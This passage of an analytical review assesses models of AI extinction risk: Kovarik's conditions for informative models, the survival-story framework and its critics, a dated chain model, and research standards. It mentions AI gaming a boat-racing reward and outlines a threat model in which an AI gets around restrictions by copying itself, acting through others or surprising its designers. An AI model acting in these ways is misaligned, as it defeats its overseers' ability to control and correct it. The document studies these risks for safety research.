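Nobody should test the law directly, and even indirect tests may require building dangerous AI, so Kovarik and colleagues look for theoretical evidence. They explain their method with a story about Alice, who points a rocket at the Moon, and Bob, who says it will miss because the Moon moves. A crude two-dimensional model could settle the argument, but only if it includes the Moon's motion and size. The Moon travels about one kilometre a second and has a radius of about 1,700 km, so an unsteered rocket aimed at its centre will miss if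 the flight takes more than about half an hour.

### What an informative model must contain

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to a four-step argument for the law. Each step gives a condition that a model must meet before anyone can use it to evaluate the argument.

| Step in the argument | Condition on the model | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Things people care about, such as being alive, are not basic elements of the model | An agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
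| A badly specified goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | The agent can modify or dismantle virtually anything | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | The agent can act through others, copy itself, break the restrictions physically or surprise its designers (one of these is enough) | A copy of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

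The modeller must also have tried to make the model at least somewhat accurate. Chess meets this condition as a model of the board game, but not as a model of a medieval war.

The off-switch game fails most of these conditions. The human's payoff is a basic quantity, U, the machine has only three actions, and nobody in the game can die. These tractability assumptions keep the proof to a few lines.

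A rigorous result also requires that experts can find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal they are interested in, and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Kovarik and colleagues argue that each of those conditions makes the analysis harder, so they suspect that any model rich enough to be informative will be too complex to analyse rigorously. For example, a world of just 300 objects, each either intact or dismantled, has more possible arrangements than there are atoms in the observable universe, even if the agent cannot copy itself or negotiate with people.

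The number of arrangements alone doesn't establish this conjecture. The off-switch theorem covers infinitely many possible beliefs about U. Somebody might likewise prove what nearly all goals have in common without working out the best strategy for any of them.

The condition about human values may be a more serious obstacle. To prove anything about extinction, the modeller has to define, in terms of the model's basic elements, when its people are dead. But the AI's designers must be unable to write this definition into the AI's goal. The modeller could assume that the designers know less about the model's world than the modeller does, but would then have to justify how much less.

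### Could a real risk be invisible?

If proofs are too hard and experiments too dangerous, AI could pose a real risk of extinction that current scientific methods cannot detect. In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, an overview of his posts on the subject, Kovarik says he hopes this idea will be useful for advocacy. Some people doubt the risk because nobody has described it rigorously.

The lack of a rigorous model of extinction risk from AI should be more reassuring the more likely researchers were to find one if the risk was real. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20 per cent, and researchers had no chance of finding a rigorous model of an unreal risk. If they had a 90 per cent chance of finding one for a real risk, their failure should lower the estimate to 2.4 per cent. If they had only a 2 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to 19.7 per cent.

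A critic could object that this reasoning would excuse any untested claim. For example, an optimist could claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will make everyone immortal, and that no simple model can capture how. The calculation partly answers this objection, because failing to find a proof never raises the estimate above 20 per cent. The calculation weakens one argument for dismissing the risk, but the 20 per cent estimate itself needs other support.

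Kovarik and colleagues do not answer the objection directly, but their claims are modest enough that it has limited force against them. A reader of *Extinction Risks from AI*, the online post announcing the paper, thought literal extinction was an odd outcome to study. Kovarik replied that the aim was more to find out which properties a model needs than whether the arguments succeed. The researchers also accept that a model too complex for proofs can still be useful for experiments, and that it may be possible to split the problem into independent parts and study each with a simpler model.

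Some parts of the argument already have evidence. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI system found an exploit its designers had not foreseen, which let it go round in circles instead of racing. That supports the claim that AI can surprise its designers, but not the claim that such surprises would kill everyone. A policymaker can conclude without a proof that a serious risk is possible, which is a reason not to wait for one. This work does not estimate the risk or provide a way to choose between precautions.

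### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways.

| Survival story | Why people survive | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
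|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can build extremely powerful AI | More computing power keeps improving AI | Work on less dramatic harms |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | The AI's goals give it no reason to destroy people | AI and people compete for resources and control | Improve alignment methods and treat AI systems well |
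| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous AI | Small risks add up over thousands of years | Invest in monitoring and ways to shut AI down |

The long-run risk of oversight failing is easy to underestimate. If oversight has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the stories' probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. If every story has a 50 per cent chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. It is 0.01 per cent for an optimist who gives each story 90 per cent, and 66 per cent for a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to survival,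 which is only about three times as probable for the optimist as for the pessimist. "Destruction" includes near-extinction and a general loss of human autonomy, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction alone.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a plateau can get below that only by giving alignment and oversight a combined chance of success of more than 75 per cent. This is a good way to make optimists say what they are relying on. But the conclusion depends on the judgement that such confidence would be unreasonable, and that judgement does not follow from the multiplication.

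### Stories that depend on each other

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but criticises the linear picture behind it, in which each layer of protection acts on its own. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50 per cent chance of success in general, and half of that chance depends on aligned AI. If alignment fails, the chance of successful oversight falls to 25 per cent, provided the other methods work equally well with or without alignment. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. Grossi gets 10.4 per cent by also allowing for methods of oversight that depend on a ban.

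The formula can accommodate this, since its probabilities are already conditional on the earlier stories having failed. The error would come from the numbers people enter, as those who know little about a story may well enter 50 per cent without considering what the earlier failures imply.

Grossi's other objection, that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, is harder to answer. Adding a catch-all story with a 50 per cent chance halves the result to 3.1 per cent. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance, the result is 0.4 per cent. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, so Grossi doubts that anyone can give even a range for the risk without first assuming something about them.

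In a later reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a similar point from the philosopher Leonard Dung and call their result an upper bound. They doubt it is much too high, and compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. But we can make that prediction because we have seen many friends miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation live with extremely powerful AI for thousands of years. The result is an upper bound only if the individual estimates are right, and an overlooked dependence like Grossi's would make it too low.

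### Using the framework to make decisions

The framework can also help rank interventions. One character in *AI Survival Stories*, the "alignment fan", gives the four stories chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent, in the order of the table, so the probability of destruction is 21.6 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of alignment would lower it by 4.3 points, while adding ten to the chance of a ban would lower it by 2.7. The "cultural plateau fan" gives the stories 5, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. On those figures, the same increase would lower the probability of destruction by 6.8 points for a ban and 6.0 for alignment. In both cases, the extra ten points reduce the probability most when added to the story that was already most likely.

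These rankings assume that the interventions cost the same and do not affect the other stories. Grossi describes a case where the second assumption fails. After an accident, the public turns against AI and research funding dries up, but somebody builds powerful AI anyway, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. Suppose a campaign raises the alignment fan's chance of a ban from 20 to 30 per cent but, if it fails, lowers the chance of oversight from 40 to 30 per cent. The probability of destruction then rises slightly, from 21.6 to 22.1 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that decision-makers may need the probability of destruction under each strategy more than a single overall figure. Estimates for each strategy could include such side effects.

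*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh, 2025) questions the assumption that one success ends the danger. The objection draws on *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society. AI could cause accumulative harm even if it stopped improving. There might also be no early accident to prompt a ban. Similarly, banks became fragile for years before the financial crisis without failures that led to stricter rules. Vredenburgh therefore recommends monitoring and stress tests.

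Cappelen and colleagues reply that a technical plateau, as they define it, requires AI to be too weak to cause extinction even over hundreds of years. This definition keeps the formula correct but makes a plateau less likely, so anyone who based an estimate on whether AI will stop improving has to revise it.

Vredenburgh also considers a government that applies the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. If developers release 100 AI systems and each adds a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent would permit each release on its own but forbid all 100 together. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year of development makes later development more likely, and that a government should impose a ban when the growing risk passes the limit. But this answer already treats the releases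 as a series, so the government still has to choose whether to evaluate each release or the whole series before it can apply the limit.

Vredenburgh argues that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues say they support using accidents to win a ban, but not causing them, so the two sides disagree less about accidents than it may seem.

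### When the order of events matters

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps that lead to catastrophe. A modeller with a background in health economics later reviewed writing about such estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum and similar sites. The modeller found many methods for refining the probabilities but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. It contains no dates, so it cannot represent a race between catastrophe and a solution to the alignment problem.

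When the modeller added dates from a survey of people concerned about AI risk and kept each probability at the survey's average, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution in 2060. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always arrive too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first.

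A solution can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if its average date is later than the catastrophe's. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2050 or 2060, and a solution in 2053 or 2067. The average dates are 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, but in one of the four combinations the solution arrives in 2053, before a catastrophe in 2060. If the dates are independent, a risk of 10 per cent falls to 7.5 per cent.

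The new figure is lower partly because something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first in some runs, and that part of the reduction does not make humanity any safer. The model also assumes that a solution arrives in one step and removes the risk completely. But unlike a chain without dates, it can represent the benefit of a delay. In the model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk. An estimate such as 9.8 per cent should therefore come with a description of the structure that produced it, because more accurate probabilities would not have revealed that the dates were missing.

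### Standards for evidence

Other fields have rules for documenting and checking claims about rare disasters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety, with a scoring scheme and four levels of disclosure for sensitive findings. Its central idea is that safety claims should have stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the consequences of being wrong. The code is meant to make research easier for outsiders to check, and it does not certify any AI system as safe.

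In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is entirely below 28 per cent. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured lists of uncertainties or numerical estimates of remaining risk.

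These standards would improve chain models, up to a point. Listing the uncertainties would reveal that someone had set the probability of a catch-all scenario to zero without saying so, but it would not show what the probability should be. Independent checking is more promising if the second team builds its own model structure before seeing the first team's, since repeating the same multiplication would only catch arithmetic errors.
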